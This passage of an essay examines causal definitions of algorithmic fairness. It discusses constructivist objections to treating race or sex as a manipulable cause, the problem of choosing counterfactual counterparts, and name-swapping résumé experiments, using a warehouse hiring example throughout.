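Kohler-Hausmann accepts that an experiment nobody could run might still define an effect. She thinks the debate over manipulation misses the main problem, which is the idea of race that the experiment presupposes. Social constructivists hold that racial categories came out of slavery, colonization and segregation, not biology, so being Black in the United States partly consists in having a certain place in the social order they produced. A graph with an arrow from race to neighborhood instead treats segregation as something that happens to people who already have a race. She compares this to asking what effect being Germany instead of Uruguay has on a country while holding its history, language and institutions fixed, which would leave nothing German to have an effect.

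*What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) uses the argument to challenge modularity, the assumption that an analyst can change one causal pathway without changing the others. Suppose couples began to share childcare equally. In the warehouse model, the −2 in the equation for work history becomes zero and nothing else changes. But recruiters may mark women down because they expect them to leave, and that expectation is part of what being a woman means in this labor market. If women's careers changed, the expectation would probably fade, and so would the direct penalty.

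This is a good objection to reading a path-specific effect as a forecast of social change. Kohler-Hausmann makes it against Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson, who interpret an adjusted racial gap in health as the gap that would remain if Black and white families had the same distribution of social and economic circumstances. She asks why race would be related to health in the same way in a society that different. The objection is less effective against the definition itself, which changes one person at a time. Many women have unbroken careers, and one more would not change what recruiters think of women. If a program makes the decision, the penalty stays until someone retrains the program.

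The constructivist objection is strongest against the direct path. To isolate that path, an analyst holds fixed everything else that distinguishes the groups, until race is only a sign on the body or the page, like freckles. Kohler-Hausmann sees no principle for deciding where to stop. In one of her examples, a case in which she had submitted an expert report, none of the 95 defendants in 18 New York robbery stings was white. The judge refused to order the government to disclose how it chose its targets, partly because the defendants could not identify a white person with a comparable record who had told an informant about robbing drug dealers and was then left alone. Each added condition of this kind can remove another way that race affects who becomes a target. Phenomenal World (2020) describes the direct effect as what is supposed to be left "over and above backdrop racial disparities".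 If those disparities are part of what race is, it is unclear what the remainder measures.

Showing that an employer responds to a bare sign also doesn't explain what is wrong with responding to it. In Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019), the philosopher Lily Hu observes that researchers compare employers' treatment of Emilys and Lakishas, never of Katies and Claires. An employer who preferred Katies to Claires would be just as irrational, but hardly anyone would call it discrimination in the same sense. The causal effect alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so both criteria rely on the list of protected attributes to do so.

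Hu thinks the path-specific approach does better than the direct effect alone, because it can count, for example, the effect of a school's hostility to Black students on their grades. In Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019), she objects that the causal analysis then adds nothing, because if its results match our moral judgments, we learn nothing, and if they don't, we relabel the paths. But the analysis also measures the size of each path's effect, which moral judgment cannot supply. A firm can decide that the job requires fitness and that caring for children should not count against anyone, and still not know how many points women lose through each path, or that a bonus on one path is hiding a penalty on another.

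Counterfactual fairness avoids part of the constructivist objection because it counts all paths and so doesn't need a boundary between race and its effects. If someone argues that interrupted careers are part of being a woman in this labor market, the analyst can include the career gap, B, in A and change both together. Maria's counterpart still has a 7 on the test and four years of unbroken work, so every rule gets the same verdict as before. Under the path-specific criterion, including B in A would merge the path through the career gap with the direct path.

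A status can be entirely socially constructed and still affect an individual's life. Law and institutions create citizenship, for example, but it makes sense to ask how a noncitizen's life would have gone had she been born a citizen under the same laws and borders.

But counterfactual fairness also needs a part of the person that the attribute never affected. Kohler-Hausmann takes her title from a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white makeup and finds that shopkeepers and bankers give him things for free. The makeup changes what other people see. Imagining Murphy as white from birth is different, she writes, because living as a Black man formed every aspect of him, leaving nothing to carry into the other world. A defender can answer that U_B only records that Maria has worked a year longer without a break than the average woman, and isn't meant to be a part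 of her that her sex never affected. That answer is coherent, but it makes the criterion less personal than it sounds. Maria's position among women carries over to the other world, and equating that with a position among men is a choice about how to compare the groups.

### Who would the other person have been?

Assuming it does make sense to imagine Jamal, a Black high school student, as white, Hu asks which white student he would be. Jamal has a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black school, and Hu describes three possible white counterparts, all called Greg. The last column adds an employer who calls back anyone with a grade average of at least 3.85.

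| Student | School | Grade average | Callback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamal | Pomona, mostly Black | 3.7 | No |
| Greg | Pomona | 3.7 | No |
| Greg1 | Pomona | 3.9, adjusted for the racial gap at that school | Yes |
| Greg2 | Diamond Ranch, mostly white | 3.82, adjusted for the national racial gap | No |

The employer treats Jamal unfairly if his counterpart is Greg1, and fairly if it is either of the others. With a cutoff of 3.8, Greg2 would also get a callback. Hu doubts that anything could settle which counterpart is the right one, since each gap is equally well grounded in fact.

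Part of her puzzle is which causal paths to include. The original Greg differs from Jamal only in race, as in a test for a direct effect. Greg1 also has different grades but attends the same school, while Greg2 has different grades and a different school. Once the analyst has chosen the paths and put the school in the graph, the natural adjustment for a student who stays at the same school is the gap within that school. The analyst still has to specify whether Jamal's ancestors, who would presumably have been different people, would have had more money. Maria's case requires fewer assumptions, because a brother would have had the same parents and grown up in the same house.

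Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) argue in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* that the truth of a counterfactual can depend on which similarities between possible worlds matter most. According to the philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, a claim such as "had Nora not been Latina, the college would have admitted her" is true if the college admits her in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which she is not Latina. If Nora's school matters more than her family's income, one set of worlds is closest, and if income matters more, another is, so the claim can be true on one ranking and false on the other. Pearl answers that people share a mental model of how the world works. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people see society from different positions and form different models of it. The argument over how freely women chose their departments at Berkeley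 supports their reply.

Some of their criticism misses counterfactual fairness, though, because they misstate it. They take it to assume that everything about a person except race stays the same, and they write the condition as

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a') = y | X = x, A = a').

The last term should be A = a. As printed, the formula compares two different people who have the same record, so F + B would pass and F + B + 3A would fail.

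Underspecification is a bigger problem under the correct definition of counterfactual fairness. Since every path carries the change, the analyst has to fill in every feature of the counterpart that the rule uses. The definition allows a probability distribution over counterparts, so a model could include many possible white families. But a rule computed from the record would then have to give all of these counterparts the same score, which is how the simulated college that had to satisfy counterfactual fairness ended up with a lottery. Under a path-specific criterion, the analyst has to fill in only the features on disallowed paths, and there are none if the only disallowed path is the direct one in a computer program.

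Kasirzadeh and Smart want designers to state which theory of race they hold, whom they consulted about it and what makes two worlds similar for their purposes. These statements would expose a counterpart chosen for convenience, but they would not determine which version of Greg to use as the counterpart.

### Changing a name instead of a race

Researchers who want a better-defined counterfactual can change the race that a decision-maker perceives instead of a person's race itself. James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed this approach in 2011, with the perception of a recruiter or police officer as the treatment. The perception happens at a definite moment, so anything the applicant did earlier is background, while anything the decision-maker records afterward may be a result of the perception.

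Kohler-Hausmann uses a lawsuit over traffic stops in Alamance County, North Carolina, to show why the timing matters. An expert for the government analyzed 20,059 stop forms to see whether officers treated Latino drivers more harshly after stopping them. The judge objected that he had not controlled for factors such as drivers' behavior toward the police. But officers learn about this behavior only after they have seen the driver, and their view of the driver may affect what they report. Controlling for it could exclude from the estimate part of the discrimination the expert was looking for.

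Maya Sen and Omar Wasow (2016) proposed treating race as a "bundle of sticks", made up of elements such as names, neighborhoods and dialects. A researcher picks an element that is relevant to the question and that someone can change. Separable effects rest on a similar idea.

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan. They answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés and assigned the names at random. Résumés with typically white names got callbacks 9.65% of the time, and those with typically Black names 6.45%.

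None of the three objections applies to the claim that the names caused the 3.2-point gap. The researchers changed the names themselves, and the résumé with the other name really existed. Kusner and colleagues write about intervening on "race perception", but Kasirzadeh and Smart object that there is no agreed account of what people perceive as race. That makes the gap harder to interpret, since a name can also suggest the applicant's social class, but the names had an effect whatever employers inferred from them.

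The experiment supports the path-specific criterion, specifically as a test of the direct path or of a proxy such as a name. It gives almost no information about counterfactual fairness, because it holds the rest of the résumé fixed. Swapping names would reveal no problem with F + B, which ignores both names and sex but still lowers women's scores by three points. Greiner and Rubin acknowledge this limit, writing that their approach depends on a willingness "to exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events".

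An experimenter could also add a career gap to some of the résumés. This would measure how employers respond to gaps, which is the second half of the path from sex through work history, but not how many gaps are due to sex. The firm could avoid that question by using the rule F + B + C, which credits years of caring and requires no claim about what Maria's life would have been as a man. The reason for adopting the rule would still be that women account for most of those years.

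Kohler-Hausmann values such experiments but denies that they isolate race. In her view, a name changes how employers read everything else on the résumé, so they do not see candidates who are identical except for race. Bertrand and Mullainathan's figures fit this view. A better résumé raised callbacks from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names, although chance could explain much of that contrast. A causal model can represent such an interaction, as with the program that gave women half a point for each year of work. But with such an interaction, one cannot add up the effects of separate sticks and call the sum the effect of race.

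Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, question the common practice of equating the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment. They argue that perceiving someone's race is often bound up with perceiving the other features that matter to the decision. On this view, an officer who sees a Black man's gesture as threatening perceives the race and the threat together. If so, a comparison that changes the man's race but holds his behavior fixed may also hold fixed the judgment in dispute, that the gesture was threatening. The problem is less serious for a program that reads typed fields, unless one of those fields records a human judgment, such as a supervisor's rating.

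### What would the critics use instead?

Kohler-Hausmann would replace the counterfactual with an account of the social meanings that make up a category and a moral theory of how institutions should treat people given those meanings. On this view, the name-swapping experiment is still evidence of discrimination, because most people already believe that Lakisha and Emily should get the same response to the same résumé. Another version of the 2020 paper, *What's sex got to do with machine learning?*, suggests drawing diagrams of what constitutes a group instead of what it causes. These diagrams would still support a kind of counterfactual, about how the group's meaning would change if its features did.

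Hu's draft chapter *Discrimination, Causation, and Detecting Normative Phenomena* (February 2026) returns to theories that equate the causal effects of race with discriminatory effects. The warehouse rules already give a reason to distinguish the two, because a court applying the Carson test and a path-specific analyst would disagree about F + B + 2A even if they agreed about every effect in the model.

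In her 2019 essays, Hu argues that designers should begin with the outcomes they would expect from a just procedure. She thinks that whether it is acceptable for Stuyvesant, an elite public high school in New York, to have only a handful of Black students depends on what such schools are for, not on what grades those students would have had if their lives had been different. This is persuasive for judging whether an inequality is unjust or how many places a group should have. But the warehouse also has to decide which women to hire. It could hire the same number of women under many scoring rules, and under some of them it would reject Maria for a woman who is less fit and has worked for fewer years. To choose among those rules, the firm still has to decide what in an applicant's record should count, and how much.
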